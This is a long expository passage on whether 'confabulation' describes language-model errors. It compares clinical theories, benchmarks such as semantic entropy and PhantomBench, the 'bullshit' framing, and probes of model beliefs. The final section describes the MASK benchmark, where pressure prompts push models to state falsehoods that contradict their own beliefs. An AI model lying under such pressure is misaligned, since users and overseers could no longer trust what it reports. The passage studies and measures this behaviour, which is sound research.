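The gap is still relevant, because a model that had the right answer would not need to guess. But the two models in the table have identical gaps, and only one of them fabricates. Kalai and colleagues compare the guessing model to a student who bluffs in an exam. That is a poor match for a confabulating patient, since the student is aware of bluffing and the patient is not.

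### Repeating somebody else's error

A model can also be wrong because its training text was wrong. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, the myth may be the most likely continuation, and the model reproduces it without filling a gap in its knowledge. De Boer and colleagues exclude such cases from confabulation and call the model "simply misinformed". Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate source of error. They add that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

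The distinction makes sense for people. Someone who learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is mistaken, and no neurologist would call that confabulation. The distinction is harder to apply to a model, because the same sentence can belong in either category. ChatGPT put together the North and Thomas reference from parts. If a careless author copied it into a bibliography, others copied it from there, and a new model was trained on their papers, the new model could repeat it word for word. That model would be misinformed rather than confabulating. A reader could not tell which had happened without searching the training text, which most developers do not publish.

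De Boer and colleagues make the distinction less clear by listing "missing/biased training data" in their table of similarities as a cause of confabulation in language models. This does not quite contradict the exclusion, because biased text is not necessarily false, but a model that repeats a slanted account from its training text has not filled a gap either.

They also mention prompts that contain a false assumption, such as a request to explain why vaccines cause autism. The model might go along with the premise even if its training text contains many refutations. In that case the correct information is available, but the question leads the model away from it. People can be misled in the same way. Witnesses may "remember" broken glass after an interviewer asks how fast two cars were going when they "smashed into" each other.

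### How often models invent an answer

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, measured how often models answer questions about things that do not exist. They made more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of conference titles became "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers.

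They then asked models about the remaining names. In some questions they asked whether the named thing existed. In others they treated it as real and asked what it meant, when it originated or where it was found. They counted any reply other than an abstention as false output. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not, and on a sample of 120 replies its classifications compared well with those of four human annotators.

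Six small open models invented an answer to 33.4% of the questions about the thing's meaning, but wrongly said it existed in only 16.2% of the questions that asked this directly. The rate over all questions varied widely between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table gives results for some of the models on a smaller set of invented technical terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where?" |
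|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9.4% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on questions about invented names of events, places and creative works. It gave a false answer to between 29% and 36% of them, depending on the type, and asking directly whether the thing existed did not help.

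These rates don't describe the best chatbots of late 2026, since Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and most of the other models tested are much smaller. The researchers also tested the models without web search, though they had noticed that commercial chatbots often correctly decline to answer when a search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms that return a few results, and some hospitals or security agencies may not allow it.

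The scoring is also strict. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so anyone who knows both words can work out what the phrase would mean. A model that did so would count as having produced false output, though a doctor might call its reading reasonable. The scoring is lenient in another respect, because an abstention can itself contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false information about related subjects in 11.

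The difference between the first two columns is the hardest result to explain with the gap theory. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely said that an invented term existed when asked directly, but when asked what such terms meant, it explained about a third of them. It had the same information in both cases, but the second question implied that there was something to explain. So a model can have a usable indication that a term is invented and still explain it. Some of the difference may come from general caution, since "no" is an easy reply to a question about existence, but caution would not explain why the same model then defines the term.

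Larger models did not reliably do better either. In the Qwen 3 family, false answers generally became less common as models grew to 14 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers), then rose sharply at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B explained 50.9% of the invented terms, almost twice the figure for the 8B version. A larger model can store more facts, but they can't supply the meaning of an invented term such as "entermolecule chemistry". The model has to detect that the term is unfamiliar, and perhaps a model with more material to draw on can also construct a meaning more easily.

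Jung and Gonen tested whether questions about invented things can show how models handle gaps in their knowledge of real ones. They compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented names and real ones. The correlation was 0.76 for rare names, which appeared no more than 15 times in the collection, and only 0.32 for common ones. Models seem to treat rare and nonexistent things in much the same way. But the open models that were best at declining questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones.

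These results do not fully fit the idea that obscurity protects against fabrication, because the names presumably did not appear in the models' training data. But the names contain familiar parts, such as "Methods in" and "conference", which may be enough to trigger a signal like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### Whether patients are filling gaps

Doctors have long linked confabulation to gaps in memory. In 1972 the psychiatrist N. Berlyne defined it as a falsification of memory in clear consciousness, associated with amnesia from a physical cause. German Berrios, a historian of psychiatry, wrote in 1998 that the received view was that patients confabulate to cover up a memory deficit. He also listed several other proposed causes, including embarrassment and damage to the frontal lobes.

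A gap in memory cannot fully explain confabulation, because many people with severe amnesia do not confabulate. Among people with head injuries, those with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes confabulate much more than those with damage further back, which suggests that memory loss contributes to confabulation but is not essential to it.

The neurologist Armin Schnider has proposed an explanation for why some patients act on their false accounts. He thinks the brain normally checks whether a thought refers to present reality before the thought becomes conscious. He calls this orbitofrontal reality filtering, after a region of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. When the filter fails, an old memory can feel current. A patient who tries to leave the hospital for a former job remembers the job but no longer senses that it is over.

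Schnider's account is about spontaneous confabulation, but a language model answers prompts, so provoked confabulation is a fairer comparison. The gap theory is more plausible for provoked confabulation, which some researchers regard as a patient's attempt to compensate for a memory they cannot retrieve. Edwards had a similar idea in mind.

The comparison is weaker on subject matter, however. In one study, Korsakoff patients confabulated when asked about events in their own lives but not when asked about general knowledge. The false output that worries users of language models mostly concerns general knowledge, such as who wrote a paper or what a drug does. People with schizophrenia, whose confabulation does not seem to depend on memory loss, show the opposite pattern, confabulating more about general knowledge. So the patients whose errors are most like ChatGPT's in subject are those whose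 confabulation seems to depend least on a gap in memory. Controlled experiments on confabulation are scarce, so this contrast may not hold up.

Other theories of confabulation fit the North and Thomas reference better than gap-filling does. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store the gist of an experience separately from its exact details and can retrieve one without the other. ChatGPT's answer had the gist of a famous paper in economic history, with suitable authors and journal, but the details were wrong. Theories of source monitoring attribute confabulation to a failure to keep track of where a memory came from, and ChatGPT attributed Hicks's title to somebody else. De Boer and colleagues note that language models lack robust source tracking because they produce text without any record of its origin. On either theory, ChatGPT had a good deal of relevant material but combined it wrongly.

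A framework from 2007 divides confabulation into two faults. The patient retrieves the wrong memory and then fails to reject it. A model that produces a plausible title when its refusal circuit is off could be described similarly, but the order is different. The refusal signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on whether the name in the question is familiar, so it acts before there is an answer to check. The clinical "editor" checks a memory the patient has already retrieved. A model that reasons at length before replying could check its answer this way, but in Jung and Gonen's tests the reasoning models generally invented more answers than the others.

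The term "confabulation" can be defended without Edwards's argument. If it means a plausible false account that no working check has stopped, it applies to patients whether or not they have a memory deficit. It also applies to a model that defines a term but would have said, if asked, that the term doesn't exist.

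## How researchers measure confabulation, and why their definitions conflict

If confabulation depends on a failed check, it is hard to count, because nobody can see the failure in a single reply. Researchers therefore ask a model the same question many times and look for a pattern in the answers, though they disagree about which pattern.

### Wrong answers that change by chance

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations narrowly, as fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details, such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random draws). In the paper's example, a model given the same prompt about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation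 of the same protein.

They exclude errors that look similar but have other causes, such as when a model repeats a misconception from its training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or reasons badly in a systematic way. They think putting all of these under "hallucination" is unhelpful.

However, their method detects only the variation, not its cause. DeepSeek-V3's miscounts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" varied, but they came from a poor way of counting letters, which is arguably a systematic failure of reasoning. The method would still flag the question as likely to produce confabulations.

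It has three steps.

1. The researchers sample several answers to one question, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. They also take one answer at a very low temperature, which stands for the model's best answer.
2. A second language model groups the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
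3. The researchers compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

For a question $x$ and groups $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

To find $P(c \mid x)$, they add up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Some developers do not release these probabilities, in which case the share of answers in each group works about as well.

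Take the three wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday, and suppose that a model gives ten answers, of which four are 3 July, three are 15 June and three are 1 January. Then

$$\text{SE} = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers were 3 July, the result would be $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. Ten different dates would give the highest possible value for ten answers, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

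Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, without checking them against the correct answer, so a high value is only a warning that an answer may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a mistaken warning. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The step that groups answers by meaning treated these as different, so the method predicted a confabulation although the model was right.

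### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

The main test covered six open models and five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple mathematics. The researchers withheld the passages that normally come with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors when they had them. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

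Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts each different wording as a different answer, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687.

To test the method on longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little other coverage online. They extracted 150 factual claims and found that 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average entropy across the questions predicted the false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

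These tests measure how well the method predicts errors of any kind. Farquhar and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were confabulations in their sense, and the 45 false claims may include some that GPT-4 would have repeated every time. They reason that such consistent errors lower the scores, so the method should detect true confabulations somewhat better than it detects errors in general. They also take its success as a sign that confabulations are a principal category of error. That is plausible, but the method could outperform others even if most errors were not confabulations.

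Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the two kinds of error separately. They called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which was below chance in six of eight tests. Scores below chance make sense because identical answers have no entropy, while correct answers often vary a little, so the method ranks the correct answers as more likely to be wrong.

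Farquhar and colleagues attribute consistent errors to bad training data. If the cause were mostly popular myths, different models should repeat the same errors. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and may know more of the answers, so this is weak evidence against the explanation. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open.

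### Errors that no rephrasing corrects

Kim and colleagues define confabulation by whether a model's error persists. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. They then give each question one of three labels.

- If at least one of the new replies is correct, the error is a semantic illusion. The model has the fact but does not always produce it.
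- If no reply is correct but at least one admits uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty. This does not count as a hallucination, because the model has given the user some warning.
- If no reply is correct and none admits uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. The fact is probably missing from the model or out of reach.

They chose the word for its clinical link with gaps in memory, so the choice depends on the contested gap theory.

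The study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions with short answers. The models were given no outside information. The results may not carry over to the large models behind leading chatbots. The researchers prepared 30 paraphrases of each question, though the labels settled after about ten. They labelled the questions twice, first with three instructions that asked only for a short answer, and then with a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

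| Share of wrongly answered questions | Three plain instructions | With "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

One extra instruction removed almost nine-tenths of the confabulations. This fits the view that models guess because their training and testing reward it. But part of the drop follows from the definition, because a single "I don't know" moves a question out of the confabulation group even if the model confidently stated a falsehood every other time. The models still lacked a correct answer to these questions, and would still answer most of them falsely without the extra instruction.

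The semantic illusion label is just as easy to earn, because one correct reply is enough. With 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings, a model gets 450 chances. Suppose it knew nothing about a birthday and picked a date at random each time. The probability of at least one hit would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{450} \approx 0.71$$

and a hit would count as evidence that the model had the fact. Real answers are much less random than this, and a typical semantic illusion in the study came out right for 13 to 17% of the paraphrases, which is more than luck would produce on a birthday. But luck goes further when there are only a few plausible answers. Kim and colleagues did check that the paraphrases gave nothing away. They did not set a level that a guessing model would reach.

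They also acknowledge that more rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on how much knowledge is out of reach.

### Which errors the existing methods catch

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. When the labels allowed for "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained.

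One might object that errors chosen because they persist when the question is rephrased are bound to be hard to correct. The researchers reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears with methods that do no rephrasing. This answers only part of the objection, because a question that a model never gets right is presumably also harder than one it sometimes gets right, and most methods would do worse on harder questions whatever the type of error.

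The results also depended on how each method measured uncertainty. Methods that use the model's internal activity were the best of this group at finding confabulations, which express no doubt in the text. Methods that compare the meanings of repeated answers, as semantic entropy does, were the best at correcting semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues had expected this, since they define a semantic illusion by inconsistency between samples. That inconsistency is also half of Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a confabulation. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, is an author of both papers, but the later paper does not cite the earlier one or explain why it defines "confabulation" differently.

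Their audit of 91 papers suggests that this is part of a wider problem. Besides the 35% that counted only confident or plausible errors, 40% counted any factual error however confident the model sounded, 21% counted text unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted text that contradicted itself. Only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. About 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of these had never tested whether rewording the question would help.

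The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen thought it mattered whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. The sample is small, and people who answer a survey about definitions may care about them more than most, but the results suggest that the inconsistent definitions in the literature come more from habit than from disagreement.

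### Four patterns under two definitions

The table compares the two definitions on four invented sets of ten answers, assuming that the model's first answer was wrong and that rewording the question doesn't change the pattern.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and always wrong: 3 July four times, 15 June three times, 1 January three times | 1.09 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
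| The same wrong answer every time: 3 July ten times | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Varied and sometimes right: KRAS G12D six times, KRAS G12C four times | 0.67 | Confabulation, when the answer is wrong | Semantic illusion |
| Never right but sometimes unsure: 3 July four times, 15 June three times, "I don't know" three times | 1.09 | Unclear; the wrong dates are arbitrary | Expressed uncertainty |

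Only the varied and always wrong answers are confabulations under both definitions. They also best fit Edwards's idea of filling a gap.

One definition excludes a wrong answer that never changes, while the other treats it as central. The clinical meaning of confabulation does not resolve this conflict. Patients can hold to a false account despite contrary evidence, which is closer to persistence than to random variation, but their doctors do not test whether different wording would elicit a true account. For de Boer and colleagues, whether an unchanging wrong answer counts as confabulation would depend on whether the model had learned the error from its training text.

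Farquhar and colleagues attribute variation like that in the sotorasib answers to a lack of knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues regard an occasional correct answer as proof that the model has the knowledge. Both can be partly right, because a model may have enough information to narrow the answer to two mutations but not enough to choose between them. To say more, we would need to compare how often the model was right with how often a well-informed guess would be.

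The answers that sometimes include "I don't know" have the same entropy as those that are always wrong, because the calculation treats "I don't know" as one more meaning. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues went further and gave a question the maximum uncertainty score if more than half of GPT-4's answers to it contained words such as "unknown" or "not available". That is sensible for a tool that warns users about unreliable claims, but it gives a model that usually declines to answer the same score as one that invents something different every time, and Kim and colleagues consider the difference between declining and inventing the most important one.

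Neither definition can be applied to a single reply. To find out whether ChatGPT confabulated the North and Thomas paper in either sense, someone would have had to ask the same version of the model Smerdon's question many more times.

### Confabulation as storytelling

*Confabulation*, by Peiqi Sui and colleagues, uses a measure that does apply to single replies. They define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a self-consistent story, adding plausible fiction when there is too little information. To measure how much a text resembles a story, they trained a small language model on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or not, and used the probability it gave to "story" as the score.

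They applied the score to three collections of dialogue in which other researchers had already labelled the replies.

| Collection | Average score, hallucinated replies | Average score, truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies were more story-like in all three. Sui and colleagues argue from this that false output has some value. People use stories to persuade, to make sense of events and to recover from illness, and healthy people often embellish their memories without meaning to deceive. If the tendency to confabulate is closely tied to the ability to tell a coherent story, removing the tendency might damage the ability. Sui and colleagues suggest that invented output could be useful for creative writing, designing new proteins and finding legal analogies.

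The data give this argument limited support. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, so the result there concerns human writing. BEGIN mixes human replies with output from GPT-2 and other early models. Only HaluEval uses ChatGPT, where the difference is 0.017, or about a tenth of the usual spread between replies. The link between storytelling and coherence is statistically significant over 65,287 observations, but the storytelling score explains almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004).

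Sui and colleagues say they cannot claim that storytelling causes coherence, and they have yet to test whether users benefit from such replies. They also cite research in which stories persuade people better than structured arguments, especially about health. This suggests that a false medical claim would do more harm when told as a good story than when told clumsily. The case that such replies are valuable is much stronger for fiction and brainstorming, where nobody presents the result as fact.

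### Definitions that contradict one another

Two later papers cite Sui and colleagues for the word but define it differently, and neither definition involves storytelling. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of scientific errors, uses "confabulation" for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) uses it for invented content that a translation adds to the original, sometimes only a couple of words that fit the context well.

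Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense to *ReFACT*. His method uses a program that turns each text into a point in space, with texts on similar subjects close together. Answers that share the vocabulary, names and form of a correct answer occupy one region. Marín calls an answer outside this region a confabulation and a false answer inside it a factual error. Saying that the capital of Australia is Sydney is a factual error, because "Sydney" is the kind of answer the question calls for. The North and Thomas reference would probably not count as a confabulation either, because almost everything in it belongs in an answer about famous economics papers.

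To test the method, Marín had one person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, and called the results human confabulations. Unlike a confabulating patient, though, someone asked to guess knows they are guessing. Marín's geometric definition also fits his own examples poorly. An invented answer about a type of American pension account contained only financial terms and stayed close to the correct answer, so it did not meet the definition even though he had collected it as a confabulation.

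However, his reason for using a human writer is good. In many test sets, including HaluEval, researchers told a model to write false answers, and the text may carry traces of that instruction. This is another reason to doubt the small difference that Sui and colleagues found in HaluEval.

Some papers still use "confabulation" in its original technical sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers that a model gives when it lacks the knowledge to support them.

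### What a reported confabulation rate can mean

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong. On 20 of them its answers vary and are never right, on 30 it always gives the same wrong answer, on 40 its answers vary and are sometimes right, and on 10 it is never right but sometimes says that it is unsure. At least 60 of these are confabulations under the definition based on arbitrary answers, and 50 are under the definition based on persistence. Two papers could report rates of 60% and 50% and appear to agree, although only 20 questions would count as confabulations under both definitions.

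The reported rate also depends on the denominator. Kim and colleagues report confabulations as a share of wrong answers. If the model in the example had answered 400 questions, its 50 persistent errors would be 50% of its mistakes but 12.5% of its answers. Semantic entropy is a score, so researchers who use it must also choose a cut-off. A nine-to-one split between two answers scores 0.33 and an even split scores 0.69, so a cut-off between those scores would flag only the even split.

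A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will mislead its users. It is more useful for comparing models that one team has tested with the same questions, instructions and settings. Even then, the instructions should resemble those of the intended use, because a single sentence about saying "I don't know" lowered the rate from 36% to 4%.

Whether larger models appear to confabulate less can depend on the definition. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much less common as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or rose slightly. A researcher who counts the varying errors as confabulation would conclude that larger models confabulate less. One who counts the self-consistent errors might find no improvement, and would find that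 confabulation makes up a growing share of all errors.

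## Whether the model believes what it says or means to deceive

A patient who confabulates believes the story and is not trying to fool anyone. A language model that believed its false answer would likewise be honest but mistaken. For a model, however, sincerity and the absence of deceit need separate evidence, because a model without beliefs would be incapable of either sincerity or deceit.

### The case that models have no beliefs

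The simplest argument that a model's false references don't express beliefs is that the model is trained to predict text. It would have produced a real title the same way it produced the false one, "A Theory of Economic History", without checking that the paper existed. By this argument, its correct references don't express beliefs either.

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) describe an emerging consensus that people confabulate largely unconsciously, in an attempt to make sense of events that matter to them and to communicate with others. They see no evidence that chatbots do anything like this.

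A chatbot's assured tone is not evidence of belief. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with the faces people see in clouds. ChatGPT often apologises when a user corrects it, and Pantsar and Fabry note that this strengthens the impression that it was committed to telling the truth. But people usually write an apology after being corrected, so a program that predicts text would tend to produce one whether or not it believed anything.

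Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann weaken the argument from training in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection rewards reproduction, not true belief, but an animal that keeps track of where the food is will probably leave more offspring. A model may likewise predict text better if something inside it keeps track of what is true, because so much text describes the world. Experiments are needed to find out whether any model does this.

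### The case that models have something like beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it towards a false one, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when someone in southern France asks the way to the capital. They also cite evidence from inside models. A network that learned the board game Othello keeps a representation of the board, and the Llama 2 models have structured representations of space and time.

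Freire and colleagues accept that what AI systems do can be described "as if" it involved goals, memory or inference, but they treat whether a system actually understands or intends something as a separate question for each capacity. They discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The stance can work even for a thermostat, which has no beliefs or desires.

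Researchers also look for signs of belief in a model's internal activity. They run statements that they know to be true or false through the model and record the activity at one layer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Then they fit a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to the labelled statements. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activity contains information that correlates with truth. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar classifier to predict whether the model was about to answer a question correctly, and compared it with semantic entropy.

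A model's internal activity can conflict with its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored possible answers to a question in two ways, by the probability the model gave to the words and by a probe on its internal activity. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer scored higher when paired with a wrong one. Two correct wordings and three wrong answers, for example, make six pairs. If the model's probabilities favour the correct answer in three pairs, its expressed knowledge is 0.5, and if the probe favours it in all six, its internal knowledge is 1. Across three open models, internal knowledge was 40% higher on average. In some cases the internal ranking was perfect, yet the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Kim and colleagues similarly found that internal activity can reveal errors whose wording shows no doubt.

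A model can also be confidently wrong about something it can get right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that a trivial change to the prompt could make a model give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it could consistently answer correctly. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied are also confident mistakes, but in those cases the model may never have had the right answer.

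It is hard to say what a model believes in cases like these. If its belief is whatever the probe finds, it has written something it does not believe. Treating its confident answers as its beliefs would instead mean that it believes the error, but stops believing it when somebody rewords the prompt. A patient's words and actions more often indicate the same belief.

When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes often failed. Such a probe has presumably learned something that accompanies truth in its training examples rather than truth itself. Even a reliable probe may detect information that has no effect on what the model writes, and it would be odd to call that information a belief.

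### The case that the assertions belong to a character

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes a chatbot as a system that can play many characters, of which the helpful assistant is only the most familiar. Their example is a model trained on text up to 2021 that names France as the football world champions, although Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. A well-informed person in 2021 would have said the same, so on this view the statement is sincere within the role, though the underlying model has not asserted anything.

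This helps explain why a model might state something in one conversation and deny it in another. Ren and colleagues used a prompt to give GPT-4o a role, in which it made a false statement. When they then asked a follow-up question designed to take it out of the role, it often acknowledged that the statement was false. However, the candid assistant that admits this may be another character the model is playing.

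The view is less helpful to someone who has just asked for a drug dose and got a wrong answer, because most users deal only with the assistant and have nobody else to ask. It also doesn't settle the question of deceit, because a character can lie. If ChatGPT was playing a knowledgeable economist when it produced the North and Thomas reference, that economist could have believed the paper existed or been bluffing, and the reply would read the same.

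### Whether "bullshit" describes the output better

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued in "ChatGPT is bullshit" that ChatGPT neither hallucinates nor lies. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Frankfurt's sense, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, even if some of what they say is right.

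The Glasgow philosophers distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Both are speech produced without concern for truth, but only hard bullshit includes an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues with confidence that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, meaning text produced with indifference to truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing human-like text, and accuracy is a by-product. The paper is more tentative in arguing that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, because this requires treating a program's function as something like an intention. ChatGPT would then be trying to pass for a speaker with beliefs and purposes.

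"Bullshit" has a clear advantage over "confabulation", which can suggest that something unusual happens only when a sentence is false. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in which the philosophers restate their argument, says that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". But because the word applies to everything a model produces, it doesn't help a doctor work out which of ten references a chatbot invented.

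Pantsar and Fabry reject "bullshit" along with the two clinical words. Their objection to hard bullshit is convincing. Being able to describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions does not show that it intends to mislead anyone. Pointing to the people who built it changes the subject from the chatbot to its developers, and Pantsar and Fabry know of no evidence that OpenAI designed it to deceive users about its purpose. Their objection that soft bullshit still presupposes a speaker with an agenda is less convincing. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth and no attempt to mislead people about one's agenda, and something without an agenda can't attempt to mislead people about it. However, a rock also meets both conditions. The Glasgow philosophers reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion, so their reply depends largely on how the text looks.

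According to Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied in 2025 that people who recommend "bullshit" are using the kind of anthropomorphic language that many of them want others to give up. Gunkel and Coghlan do not object to metaphors, but they find "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt. The charge of inconsistency is fair. Frankfurt's bullshitter is blameworthy because he could have cared about the truth and did not, and calling a program a bullshitter attributes at least as much to it as saying it has a faulty memory. Whether "bullshit" is also less apt than the other terms depends on the output. It suits a model that guesses because guessing is rewarded, as Kalai and colleagues' comparison with a bluffing student suggests, but it poorly describes a model that gives the same wrong date every time because its training text was wrong. Osler doubts that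 there is "one true metaphor" and expects different ones to bring out different features.

*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) offers a testable definition, on which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing the content of its answer for truth. Models can bullshit in this sense, but suitable guardrails can prevent it. The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is at best a crude guardrail, because it does not check the answer. A system that looked up each reference in a library catalogue and deleted any it couldn't find would come much closer to assessing its answers for truth. Its output would depend on what is true, even though the system would not care about the truth any more than ChatGPT does.

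### How tests separate a lie from an error

Whether a model's statement is honest does not depend on whether it is true. Ren and colleagues created MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) because they thought many supposed tests of honesty measured only accuracy. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is intended to make someone accept it as true.

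1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some purpose. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different fact.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact in a neutral way, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
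3. A second language model works out what position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions. Vague wording such as "some people say" counts as taking no position.

One of the facts in MASK is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The other figures in the table are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Answers to the neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
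| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | Honest and accurate |
| 11.4% each time | 4% | Lie |
| 9% each time | 9% | Honest error |
| 9% each time | 11.4% | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Different each time | 4% | No belief, so not a lie |

In this scheme, the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations would mostly fall in the last row, because a model whose answers vary has no consistent belief to contradict. A persistent wrong answer would be an honest error. In both cases the researchers would have a reason to say that the model did not lie. They could not conclude this from the false statement alone.

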